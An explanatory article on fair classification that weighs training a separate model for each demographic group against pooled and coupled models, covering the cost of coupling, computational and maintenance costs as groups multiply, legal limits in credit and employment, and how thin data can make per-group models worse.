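# Training a separate model for each demographic group in fair classification: costs, thin data and alternatives

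## What a separate model per group is and what problem it addresses

Classification means assigning a case to one of a fixed set of categories, for example deciding whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. In machine learning, developers collect past cases whose answers they know and run a training procedure that looks for a rule matching those answers, rather than writing the rule by hand. The recorded facts about a case (income, years in a job, the brightness of each pixel) are its features, the answer is its label, and a case together with its label is a training example. The resulting rule is called a classifier, or model.

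Before training, the developer chooses a hypothesis class, the set of models that the training procedure can select from. Linear classifiers are one such class. Each multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. A loss function assigns a penalty to each mistake, and the procedure selects the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples.

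That average can hide a good deal. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which unequal treatment is a concern, and the people who share a value of it form a group (some papers and software say "cohort"). People who share a combination of values, such as women over 65 of one ethnicity, form an intersectional group. If there are $K$ groups, $n_k$ of the training examples come from group $k$, and the model's error rate on that group alone is $\ell_k$, then

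$$\text{overall error} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\ell_k .$$

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 examples come from one group and 1,000 from another, and that a model errs on 5% of the first group and 30% of the second. The overall error is 7.5%. Minimizing this figure favors a rule that adds four percentage points of error in the small group if it removes half a point in the large one, because the large group has nine times as many examples.

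This problem arises only when the best rule differs between groups. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, give several reasons why it might: the groups may really differ, the people who recorded the labels may have judged them differently, or the data may have been collected from them in different ways. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is an unreliable remedy. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, point out that other features may correlate closely with the missing attribute, and that a model may need the attribute to interpret the other features. A more direct remedy is to train one model per group and use each only on its own group.

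### Group-blind, coupled and separate models

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, makes the options easy to compare. It computes a weighted sum $t$ of the features and converts it into a probability with the function $\text{logistic}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Here $x$ denotes a person's features, including a constant 1 that gives the sum an adjustable baseline, and $w$ denotes the weights.

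A group-blind model does not receive the sensitive attribute, and everyone with the same features gets the same prediction:

$$h(x) = \text{logistic}(w^{T}x).$$

A coupled model receives the attribute as one more input. Each group gets its own adjustment $a_k$, while the weights on all other features stay common to everyone:

$$h(x,k) = \text{logistic}(w^{T}x + a_k).$$

With separate models, every group has a full set of weights of its own:

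$$h_k(x) = \text{logistic}(w_k^{T}x).$$

Group-blind and coupled models are both pooled models because a developer trains them on the data of all groups together. Dwork and colleagues call separate models "decoupled" classifiers, and Wang and colleagues call them "split" classifiers.

A coupled model and separate models both use the sensitive attribute, but the coupled model uses it only in the adjustment $a_k$, which can raise or lower a whole group's score but cannot change how much any other feature counts. For example, a short time at one address might suggest instability in a 40-year-old loan applicant, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, notes in its commentary to *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* that an elderly applicant may simply have retired and moved. A coupled logistic regression applies the same weight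 to time at an address at every age, whereas separate models for older and younger applicants can give it a large weight for one group and almost none for the other.

### Two groups that no single linear model can serve

Dwork and colleagues illustrate an extreme case of this limitation with an artificial example. Each person has one informative feature, $x_1$, and a group number, $x_2$, which is 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority. The label is either $+1$ or $-1$. In the majority, people with a positive $x_1$ have the label $+1$ and the rest have $-1$. In the minority, the labels are reversed. In each group, half the people have a positive $x_1$ and half have a negative one.

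A group-blind linear classifier can use only $x_1$. The most accurate rule is to predict the sign of $x_1$, which is correct for every member of the majority and wrong for every member of the minority.

Adding the group number gives the coupled classifier

$$\text{sgn}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b),$$

where sgn stands for the sign of the total. For the majority the total is $w_1x_1 + (w_2 + b)$, and for the minority it is $w_1x_1 + (2w_2 + b)$. Only the constant in brackets differs, so the group number moves the cutoff on $x_1$ and leaves its direction alone. Suppose $w_1$ is positive. Then people above the cutoff get $+1$ in both groups, although in the minority it is the people with a low $x_1$ who should. Wherever the cutoff for the minority lies, the only members whom the model classifies correctly are those between the cutoff and zero. The best available move is to push the cutoff so far out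 that the whole minority gets the same label, and that is right for half of them. A negative $w_1$ leaves the majority in the same position, and with $w_1$ at zero each group gets a single label for all its members. No choice of weights takes both groups above 50% at once.

Two separate classifiers solve the problem completely: predict the sign of $x_1$ for the majority and the opposite sign for the minority.

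| Model | Best accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority, given that |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 100% | 0% |
| Coupled | 100% | 50% |
| Separate | 100% | 100% |

The coupled model therefore gains something from the attribute, but only as much as a coin toss would give. Few real features will reverse their meaning between groups, but a milder form of the same conflict arises whenever a feature should have a different weight in each group. A single linear model must use one weight for all groups, usually one that suits the larger group.

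### The cost of coupling

To measure how bad the conflict can get, Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling of a hypothesis class. For a given population, take the lowest loss that any single model in the class can reach, and subtract the lowest loss that the class can reach when each group may have its own model. The cost of coupling is the largest value of this difference over all possible populations:

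$$\max_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \ell_{\mathcal{D}}(c) \;-\; \min_{\gamma\in\gamma(\mathcal{C})}\ell_{\mathcal{D}}(\gamma)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population, $\mathcal{C}$ is the hypothesis class, and $\gamma(\mathcal{C})$ contains every way of giving each group a model from $\mathcal{C}$. The models in $\mathcal{C}$ may use the group as an input, so the comparison is between coupled and separate models. The quantity also matters for fairness, because if it equals $\phi$, there is a population in which, whichever single model the developer picks, another model in $\mathcal{C}$ would lower some group's loss by at least $\phi$.

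For two groups, Dwork and colleagues prove that the cost is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers, for linear regression (with squared error as the loss) and for decision trees of bounded size. The proof for linear classifiers is the opposite-signs example in miniature. Let the feature $f$ and the group $g$ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. A linear classifier predicts 1 when $wf + vg + b \ge 0$. To be right every time it would have to satisfy four conditions:

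- $b < 0$, for $f=0,\ g=0$
- $w + b \ge 0$, for $f=1,\ g=0$
- $v + b \ge 0$, for $f=0,\ g=1$
- $w + v + b < 0$, for $f=1,\ g=1$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w + v + 2b \ge 0$, while adding the outer two gives $w + v + 2b < 0$, so the four conditions cannot all hold. The classifier therefore gets at least one of the four combinations wrong, and each makes up a quarter of the population. Separate classifiers make no errors on the same data. For linear regression, the extra loss from using a single model is exactly 1/4, because predicting 1/2 for everyone never gives a loss above 1/4. The result extends easily to logistic regression, and Dwork and colleagues expect similar bounds for neural networks of limited size, though with more work.

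A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions and makes its prediction at the end of a branch, called a leaf. Suppose a tree can have at most $2^s$ leaves, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among $s$ features and the group bit is odd or even. A separate tree for each group can check all $s$ features within that limit. A shared tree must also check the group, which takes more leaves than the limit allows. At least half of all cases therefore reach a leaf before the tree has checked the group and every feature. Predictions for those cases are right only half the time, so the shared tree's overall error is at least 1/4.

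A shared tree with twice as many leaves would avoid this problem, because it could split on the group first and then hold one group's tree on each side. If tree size is unlimited, there is no cost of coupling, because any set of separate trees can be combined into a single tree that splits on the group first. Similarly, a "coupled" logistic regression can reproduce any pair of separate ones if a developer adds the product of the group indicator and every other feature to the inputs. The cost of coupling comes from restricting the hypothesis class, which developers have a good reason to do, since richer classes need far more data to train well, especially when there are many features.

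The figure of 1/4 is of limited use to a practitioner because it describes the worst possible population, and the loss on an ordinary dataset may be close to zero. It also compares the best models in the class, which training may not find. A related measure from Wang and colleagues, the benefit-of-splitting, does not restrict the hypothesis class. It captures how much the worse-off group gains from separate models compared with a group-blind one, but it also assumes full knowledge of the population.

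### When a developer can use separate models at all

Choosing which model to use requires knowing a person's group at the time of prediction, not only in the training data. Dwork and colleagues concede that treating group membership as a known input is an oversimplification, since the information may be obscured and the definitions of the groups ambiguous. In some fields, decision-makers may not be allowed to ask about a person's group. According to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from a US banking regulator, lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, apart from listed exceptions.

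The law must also allow the decision to depend on the group. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating similar people differently because of a sensitive attribute, from disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more. Using separate models is disparate treatment because two people with identical features can get different answers based on their group. Wang and colleagues note that this can be illegal in hiring but legal and ethical in healthcare, where the aim is an accurate prediction for each patient.

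As of late 2026, US credit law rules out separate models for most sensitive attributes. Lenders may not consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, subject to narrow exceptions. The CFPB does permit the use of age in a statistically sound scoring system that treats applicants aged 62 or older at least as favorably as younger ones, and its commentary covers lenders who keep a separate scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, removed disparate-impact liability from the agency's credit rules but kept the ban on disparate treatment. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports a court challenge to the change, with briefs due into January 2027. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact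 and covers AI hiring tools, according to the National Law Review. A 1991 provision also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, which would seem to prohibit many coupled models too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, lets developers and users of AI systems process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data will not do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This suits an audit or a round of retraining, but a system that used each person's ethnicity to choose a model would need that data for as long as it ran, and would probably have to rest on some other legal ground, such as explicit consent.

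A hospital that records its patients' sex, age and ethnicity, and may lawfully use them in diagnosis, could meet both conditions. Two sexes, six age bands and five ethnic categories make 60 intersectional groups, so the hospital would have 60 models to train, store, check and keep up to date. If it also wants the models to satisfy a joint fairness goal, it has to choose them in combination, which takes more computing. Ten thousand patient records would give each group about 167 on average, with far fewer in the smallest groups. A model trained on so few examples may fit chance patterns in them and do worse on new patients than the pooled model it replaced. The hospital could merge some categories to get more data for each model, but then one model would again cover people with different needs. Dwork and colleagues say it is not clear which intersections to consider, or how far to subdivide.

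## How costs grow with the number of groups

### Counting the groups

With four age bands instead of six, the hospital would have 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 intersectional groups. Adding an attribute with five values, such as region of birth, would raise that to 200. The count grows exponentially with the number of attributes because the numbers of values multiply. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives an example with typical survey categories, in which 6 religions, 7 races, 20 countries of origin and 3 sexual orientations make 2,520 combinations.

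A developer may also want models for broader groups, such as all women or everyone over 65. Adding the value "any" to each attribute includes these groups in the count. The hospital then has 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 combinations, or 89 groups after excluding the one that covers everybody. Each patient belongs to seven of these overlapping groups, so the hospital would also need a rule for choosing among seven models.

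Developers can use far fewer models if they don't train one for every combination of demographic attributes. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) compared several ways of dividing people into groups. On a census dataset, training one model per intersectional group took 12 models, while a tree that split the population step by step used 7. On two criminal justice datasets, the tree used 4 and 2 models, compared with 6 on each for one model per intersectional group.

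### Training and tuning

Most training procedures for neural networks go through the training examples many times, and each time through is called a pass or epoch. Let $c$ be the cost of processing one example once and $E$ the number of passes. A pooled model costs $cEn$ to train. If each separate model uses only in-group data, the total is

$$cE\,(n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K) = cEn,$$

which is the same, because each example still belongs to exactly one group. With the 89 overlapping groups it would be seven times as much. If every model also trains on all the out-of-group data, each of the $K$ models processes all $n$ examples, and the total rises to $cEKn$.

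In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate skin disease diagnosis model for each group on the whole dataset, giving more weight to the images that seemed most useful for that group. The amount of training therefore grows in proportion to the number of groups. One of their datasets has 25,331 images, of which about 15,200 were for training, and each model made 200 passes through them. That is about 3 million image presentations for one model and 6 million for the two groups in the study. Forty groups would need about 122 million. The method also has to score every image's usefulness for each group before training starts.

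When each model trains only on its own group's data, the total computation equals that of one pooled model only if every model makes the same number of passes through its data, which may be too few for a small group. Xu and colleagues' networks adjust their parameters after every batch of 128 images, so a pooled model makes 119 adjustments per pass and 23,800 over 200 passes. If the same images came from 40 equal groups, each group's model would have 380 images and make only 600 adjustments over 200 passes. Making 23,800 adjustments to every model would take about 40 times as much computation in total. However, some training methods take time proportional to the square of the number of examples, and for these, splitting the data into equal groups reduces the total training time. The $K$ runs are also independent, so a developer with enough machines can do them all at once, which shortens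 the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Tuning further multiplies the number of models to train. Developers must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training, usually by trying several values and comparing the results on data that the model has not seen. Dwork and colleagues had one such setting, the weight that each group's model gives to examples from outside the group. They chose it by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They measured final performance with a second, outer five-fold split. They counted 5 × 5 × 11 = 275 regressions per dataset. That looks low, because they list 12 weights and chose a weight separately for each of two groups, which would make as many as 600. The same procedure would need up to 12,000 regressions for 40 groups.

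The number of training runs grows faster with the number of groups when each model has more settings to tune. Cai and colleagues tried all 96 combinations of two batch sizes, three training lengths, four penalty strengths and two learning rates for each of two components. Repeating a search of that size for each of 40 models would take 3,840 training runs.

How much training time matters depends on the kind of model. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) reports that small models for tables of personal data trained on a single graphics processor in times ranging from 0.42 seconds for one census dataset to 3.93 seconds for a larger one. These models differed in how they balanced accuracy against fairness, not in which group they served. At 3.93 seconds each, 40 models would take under three minutes and 3,840 runs a little over four hours, so training time is not a serious objection to separate models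 for such data. For image networks that need hundreds of passes through the data, a separate search for each group could be impractical.

The obvious way to reduce tuning is to use the same settings for every group. Xu and colleagues compared three learning rates and then used the best one throughout, and Cai and colleagues found that the same learning rates worked best on all five of their real datasets. However, sharing settings can slightly reduce accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' method, the setting that balances an image's informativeness against its similarity to the target group worked best at 0.4 for patients with light skin and 0.6 for those with dark skin.

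### Storing and running the models

Storing $K$ separate models takes $K$ times the space of storing one, whatever data they train on. ResNet-18, the image network that Xu and colleagues used, has about 11.2 million parameters (learned numbers) when it distinguishes eight diagnoses, so forty copies have about 447 million. BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards, has 109.48 million parameters according to *FairNet* (2025). The table uses four bytes per parameter, a common format.

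| Model | One copy | 40 copies | 200 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with 20 features | 84 bytes | 3.4 kilobytes | 17 kilobytes |
| ResNet-18 with eight outputs | 45 megabytes | 1.8 gigabytes | 8.9 gigabytes |
| BERT | 438 megabytes | 17.5 gigabytes | 88 gigabytes |

Disk space for any of these is cheap. Memory is a tighter limit because a model has to be loaded before it can make a prediction. A hospital with 40 copies of BERT could keep them all loaded, but they would fill or exceed the memory of many graphics processors. It could instead load each copy when a patient from its group arrives, which adds a delay.

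The amount of arithmetic per prediction does not grow with $K$, because each patient's data goes through only one model. Using separate models still loses some efficiency, because processors work fastest on large batches and patients who need different models cannot share a batch. If the hospital does not know a patient's group, it also needs another model to predict the group, as in Xu and colleagues' general design.

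Full copies are the most expensive way to give groups parameters of their own. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, keep one shared ResNet-18 and give each group only its own final layer. That layer takes 512 numbers from the network, so with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers the groups' layers add

$$K \times (512\,|\mathcal{Y}| + |\mathcal{Y}|)$$

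parameters. Two groups and two answers need 2,052. Forty groups and eight diagnoses would need about 164,000, compared with 447 million for full copies. Layer sharing does give up some of the accuracy of full separation in Xu and colleagues' tests.

*FairNet* instead attaches a small correction module to a pooled model and runs it only for minority cases. With BERT, this raised the number of parameters from 109.48 to 109.79 million. A minority case took about 16.4 billion operations, about 50% more than the 10.9 billion for BERT alone. Only 7% of cases were minority cases, so the average computation per case rose by just under 4%.

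### Choosing the models in combination

With a joint fairness goal, such as approving similar shares of every group, the developer can no longer choose each model on its own. Dwork and colleagues' decoupling algorithm handles such goals in four steps:

1. Split the training data by group.
2. For each group, train several candidate classifiers that differ in how many members they classify as positive ("approve", say, or "refer to a specialist").
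3. Record each candidate's number of positives and its error rate.
4. Go through every combination of one candidate per group and keep the combination with the lowest joint loss.

The second step takes less computation than it sounds, because with most classifiers a developer can train one model per group and get the candidates by varying that model's threshold.

A joint loss is a single figure for all the groups' classifications, and it sets out how much accuracy the developer will give up for how much fairness. Let $\ell_k$ be the error rate in group $k$, $r_k$ the share of the group that its model classifies as positive, and $\bar r$ the average of these shares across groups. One joint loss that Dwork and colleagues propose is

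$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\ell_k \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,r_k-\bar r\,\right| .$$

The first sum is the overall error and the second measures how unequal the shares are. The developer picks $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between them.

Take two groups, A and B, of 100 people each, with three candidates per group. In A, the candidates classify 30, 40 and 50 people as positive and make 12, 8 and 12 errors. In B, they classify 20, 30 and 40 as positive and make 10, 12 and 20 errors. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the joint losses in percentage points are:

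| | B: 20 positives | B: 30 positives | B: 40 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 30 positives** | 10.5 | **6** | 13 |
| **A: 40 positives** | 14.5 | 10 | 7 |
| **A: 50 positives** | 20.5 | 16 | 13 |

The most accurate candidates are the one with 40 positives in group A and the one with 20 in group B. Together they have an overall error of 9%, but their joint loss is 14.5 because their shares of positives differ by 20 points. The algorithm instead selects the candidates with 30 positives in each group, which lowers the joint loss to 6 but raises the overall error to 12%. Neither group gets its most accurate model, and a developer who looked at one group at a time could not have found this combination.

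For each group, the algorithm needs only the most accurate candidate for each possible number of positive classifications. The number of people who truly belong in the positive class is fixed, so if two candidates classify equally many people as positive, the difference between their false positives and false negatives is the same. The candidate with fewer total errors therefore has fewer of both kinds. Dwork and colleagues call a joint loss monotonic if, with the numbers of positive classifications held fixed, more errors in a group can never lower it. Under such a loss, the algorithm can discard the less accurate candidates and still find the best combination on the training data. If each model in a combination with the lowest possible joint loss is replaced by the most accurate candidate with the same number of positive classifications, the joint loss cannot rise, and the fourth step examines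 the resulting combination.

Some fairness goals give a joint loss that is not monotonic. For example, a joint loss might weigh the total of two groups' error rates against the difference between them. Dwork and colleagues show that this loss is monotonic only if the difference gets no more than half the weight. With more weight on the difference, the loss can fall when the better-served group's error rate rises.

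The trouble with the fourth step is the number of combinations. A group with $n_k$ training examples can have anywhere from 0 to $n_k$ positives, so it has up to $n_k + 1$ candidates. Multiplying across groups gives

$$(n_1+1)(n_2+1)\cdots(n_K+1) \;\le\; (n+1)^K .$$

With 10,000 patient records in two equal groups, there are about 25 million combinations of candidate models, one per group. A computer can check these quickly because each candidate's number of positives and error rate are already computed. With 40 equal groups, there are about $10^{96}$ combinations. Keeping only ten candidates per group still leaves $10^{40}$, too many to check.

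Dwork and colleagues describe the running time as polynomial in $n$, a standard mark of an efficient algorithm, but only "for constant $K$". The number of groups, $K$, is the exponent, so the search time grows with the square of $n$ for two groups, with the cube for three, and exponentially as the number of groups increases. Dwork and colleagues also expect that the search will not be the slowest part of the procedure on very large datasets, but this can hold only when there are very few groups or few candidates.

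The full search is unnecessary for many goals. If the joint loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one group, as overall error is, the developer can choose the best candidate for each group separately. The hospital would then compare at most 10,040 candidates across all groups. Dwork and colleagues' experiments used a loss of this kind, the plain average of two groups' squared errors. The developer can also skip the search by fixing the number of positives for each group in advance, since one training run per group, aimed at that number, is then enough.

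Some joint goals also have a shortcut. If every group must have the same share of positives, the developer can go through the possible shares one at a time and take each group's best candidate at that share. The work then grows in proportion to $K$. The general search takes more work because it must handle any monotonic joint loss, so a developer with one particular goal should look for a shortcut before ruling out a large number of groups.

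Tan and colleagues face a smaller version of the same problem. Their method chooses either a specialized model or the pooled one for each group, so there are $2^K$ combinations, or about a trillion for 40 groups. They find the exact optimum with integer programming, a family of methods for yes-or-no and whole-number choices that can often rule out most combinations without checking them. They justify this on the grounds that fairness studies have few groups. If the aim is only to raise the accuracy of the worst-off group, they choose the better option for each group separately, which takes $K$ comparisons.

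### Checking and maintaining every model

With 40 groups, a careful developer would measure the error in each group even for a single pooled model. Training separate models adds the work of comparing them. Cai and colleagues require that each group do at least as well with its own model as with the pooled model or any other group's model. For $K$ groups, this takes $K$ comparisons with the pooled model and $K(K-1)$ with other groups' models, for a total of $K^2$. That is 4 comparisons for two groups and 1,600 for 40, some of which will look bad by chance.

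The number of comparisons in a fairness audit that compares groups in pairs grows similarly, whether the model is pooled or separate. With 40 groups there are 780 pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) identifies this poor scaling as a weakness of many fairness measures and proposes a single measure of how strongly a model's results depend on group membership. Finding out which groups fare badly also requires searching through them. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for this search, notes that the number of intersections to search is exponential.

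Monitoring after deployment gets harder because each model sees fewer cases. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients a month and a software update corrupts one of the inputs. A pooled model would show the effect in 1,000 predictions. If the fault affects only one of 40 separate models, it would show up in only about 25 predictions a month. At an error rate of 10%, that model would normally make two or three mistakes a month, and five might be due to chance. It could take several months to be sure that something had gone wrong.

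When the hospital changes how it records a symptom, it has to retrain, check and release 40 models instead of one. But when only one group's data has changed, it can correct that group's model without changing anyone else's predictions, which is hard to do with a pooled model. A joint fairness goal reduces this advantage, because changing one group's model may also change which combination of models is best for the other 39.

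### Few experiments go beyond two groups

Monnier and colleagues say that researchers most often study two groups, and that settings with more than two are more realistic but far less explored. The experiments on separate models fit that description. Dwork and colleagues used two groups in every dataset, and so did Xu and colleagues. Tan and colleagues used two in all but one comparison, which had three racial groups. Cai and colleagues tested their own method with two to four groups, and the 12 models in their comparison were small logistic regressions. Xu, Tan, Cai and their colleagues don't report how training time, memory or serving costs change as groups are added, so an estimate for 40 groups has to rest on arithmetic rather than measurements.

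Some studies of pooled models have used more groups. Monnier and colleagues combined three binary attributes to get eight groups, and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) crossed sex with race to get ten. In the second study, several groups had very few positive examples, even though each run trained on 20,000 people.

Xu and colleagues write that fully separate models "require proportionally more resources" and that training one for every intersectional group is infeasible. This is true of their own method, where each new group adds another 200 passes through the whole dataset and another full copy of the network. But training separate models is feasible for logistic regression on a table of patient records, where 40 models train in minutes and take up a few kilobytes. The remaining work is checking and maintaining the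 models, and any search for a joint optimum.

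## Why thin data can make a separate model worse

Even if a hospital can afford 40 separate models, the ones for smaller groups may perform poorly because they have too little training data, as *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) warns.

A model's excess error on a group is its error there minus the error of the best model in the hypothesis class for that group. A pooled model has excess error mainly because it applies one rule to groups that need different ones. This part of its error, the pooling bias, does not shrink as the developer collects more records of the same kind. A separate model has no pooling bias, but it picks up chance patterns from its limited sample, which adds estimation error. The pooled model has much less estimation error because it learns from all $n$ examples instead of the group's own $n_k$. Splitting helps a group only if it removes more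 pooling bias than the estimation error it adds.

### The gain from splitting with unlimited data

Wang and colleagues begin by assuming unlimited data, which removes estimation error from the comparison. Let $L_k(h)$ be the loss of model $h$ on group $k$. For two groups, they define the benefit-of-splitting as

$$\epsilon_{\text{split}} = \min_{h}\max_{k} L_k(h)\;-\;\max_{k}\min_{h} L_k(h).$$

The first term is the worse-off group's loss under the best single group-blind model, and the second is the worse-off group's loss when each group has its own best model. The difference is never negative, because the group-blind model could serve as each group's own model.

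How large it is depends on how the groups' features and labels compare. Let $y_k(x)$ be the share of people in group $k$ with features $x$ whose label is 1, and let the loss be the average gap between $h(x)$ and $y_k(x)$. Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\epsilon_{\text{split}} \le \min\Big\{\min_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_k\big[(y_1-y_0)^2\big]}\,\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}}\,,\;\; \tfrac12\max_k \mathbb{E}_k|y_1-y_0|\Big\},$$

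where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is an average over group $k$ and TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the groups' features are. It is 0 if the features have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all.

The benefit is zero if features relate to labels in the same way in both groups, so that $y_1 = y_0$. It is also zero if the groups' features never overlap, since a sufficiently flexible group-blind model can then apply each group's rule where that group's members lie. The benefit is largest when the groups have similar features but different relations between features and label. If their feature distributions are identical, it is exactly half the average disagreement, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|y_1-y_0|$. This is because, for any $x$, the gaps between the model's prediction and $y_0$ and $y_1$ add up to at least $|y_1-y_0|$. The two groups'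 losses therefore add up to at least the average disagreement, so the larger loss must be at least half of it.

Suppose that the right answer differs between two such groups for 20% of people and is certain once the group is known. Any group-blind model will be wrong for at least 10% of people in one of the groups, while separate models make no errors. A developer who looks only at overall error would see a much smaller gain. Wang and colleagues show that separate models reduce overall loss by at most the smaller group's share of the population times the average disagreement among its members. In this example, if the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, the reduction is at most one percentage point.

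These quantities depend on the true distributions, which a developer has to estimate. Wang and colleagues reduce the calculation to two small optimization problems for one version of the measure, which is based on false positive and false negative rates. The inputs are a classifier that predicts a person's group from the features and one classifier per group that predicts the label. On artificial data with 10,000 examples per group, this method estimated the true benefit more accurately than training group-blind and separate models and comparing them. Few small groups could supply 10,000 examples, so the benefit is hardest to estimate when a developer most needs to know it.

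### When a richer model removes the need to split

The hypothesis class also matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature $x$ that follows a bell curve of standard deviation 1 in each group, centered on $-\mu$ in the first group and $\mu$ in the second. The label is 1 for people above $-\mu$ in the first group and for people below $\mu$ in the second.

Suppose first that the class contains only threshold rules, which predict 1 for everyone above some cutoff or for everyone below it. A rule that predicts 1 above a cutoff can be perfect for the first group but is wrong for at least half of the second, wherever the cutoff lies. The reverse is true of a rule that predicts 1 below a cutoff. The benefit of splitting is therefore 1/2, however far apart the groups are.

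If the class contains intervals, which predict 1 between two cutoffs, the interval from $-\mu$ to $\mu$ is wrong only for members of the first group above $\mu$ and members of the second below $-\mu$. It misclassifies 2.3% of each group when $\mu = 1$ and about 3 people in 100,000 when $\mu = 2$. Splitting then has almost no benefit because the feature largely identifies a person's group. When $\mu = 0$, however, the groups have identical features and opposite labels, as in Dwork and colleagues' example, and no group-blind rule of any shape can classify both accurately.

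The same reasoning applies to neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, and under a smoothness condition, Wang and colleagues show that the benefit of splitting is at most the sum of two terms. The first vanishes when the groups' features do not overlap. The second is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the number of units halves it. A developer whose groups have clearly different features could therefore try a more flexible pooled model before splitting.

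The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. It is a common measure of how flexible the class is, and so of how much data it needs. Linear classifiers with nine features and a constant have a VC dimension of 10. Sometimes one class can label cases in more ways than another with the same VC dimension. For example, thresholds in both directions and intervals both have a VC dimension of 2. Thresholds can label any two points in all four ways but cannot pick out only the middle one of three. Intervals can pick out the middle point but not the outer two without it.

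### The penalty for a small sample

With limited data, the benefit can turn negative. Wang and colleagues compare the group-blind and separate classifiers that training would actually produce, and they measure the difference in the worse-off group's loss on new cases, $\hat\epsilon_{\text{split}}$. Their Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta_{\max} - \widehat{\mathrm{TV}} - 3\lambda - \Omega \;\le\; \hat\epsilon_{\text{split}} \;\le\; \Delta_{\min} + \Omega .$$

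Here $\Delta_{\max}$ and $\Delta_{\min}$ come from applying both separate classifiers to each group's training examples and counting how often they disagree; they are the larger and the smaller of the two rates. $\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the distance between the groups' features in the training data, and $\lambda$ is the separate classifiers' average training error. The penalty for limited data is

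$$\Omega = 4\max_k\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(6n_k)+2\ln(8/\delta)}{n_k}},$$

where $D$ is the VC dimension. Apart from the logarithms, it grows as $\sqrt{D/n_{\min}}$, with $n_{\min}$ the size of the smallest group. Quadrupling that group's data roughly halves the penalty, while adding records to the larger group does not reduce it at all.

For $D = 10$, 500 examples in the smallest group and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is $20\ln 3{,}000 + 2\ln 160 \approx 170.3$, so

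$$\Omega \approx 4\sqrt{170.3/500} \approx 2.33 .$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the true difference must lie between $-1$ and 1, and a penalty of 2.33 makes the bound uninformative. The smallest group would need about 3,300 examples to bring the penalty below 1 and nearly half a million to bring it down to 0.1. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible population and for every classifier in the class at once. It shows what the outcome depends on but does not estimate how much harm a small group would suffer.

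Even without the penalty, a positive guarantee is hard to obtain because the bound subtracts three times the training error. If the groups have identical features and the separate classifiers disagree on 40% of cases but err on 5% of their training examples, the guaranteed gain is $0.20 - 0.15 = 0.05$. The separate classifiers are also compared with a group-blind model trained to minimize the worse-off group's error, which would often be harder to beat than an ordinary pooled model that minimizes overall error.

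### A break-even calculation

Linear regression, which predicts a number such as blood pressure, allows a more useful estimate. Suppose that a group's outcomes equal a weighted sum of $d$ features plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, use a standard formula for how much the estimated weights $\hat w$ vary from one training sample of $n$ records to another:

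$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,S^{-1},$$

where $S$ is the average of $xx^{T}$ over the population. The prediction for a person with features $x$ then has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,x^{T}S^{-1}x$. People with unusual features have higher values of $x^{T}S^{-1}x$ and so less certain predictions, but its average over the whole population is exactly $d$. The average squared error from estimation is therefore

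$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Take a hospital with 20,000 patient records, 20 features (counting the constant) and a noise variance of 1. Let the pooling bias be 0.05, meaning that the best pooled rule differs from the group's own best rule by 0.05 in average squared terms. If the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, a difference of 0.05 in each of the 20 weights would produce this, since $20\times0.05^2=0.05$. If the group's features are distributed much like everyone else's, the excess errors are

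$$\text{separate: } \frac{20}{n_k}, \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } 0.05+\frac{20}{20{,}000}=0.051 .$$

They are equal when $n_k = 20/0.051$, or about 392 in-group records.

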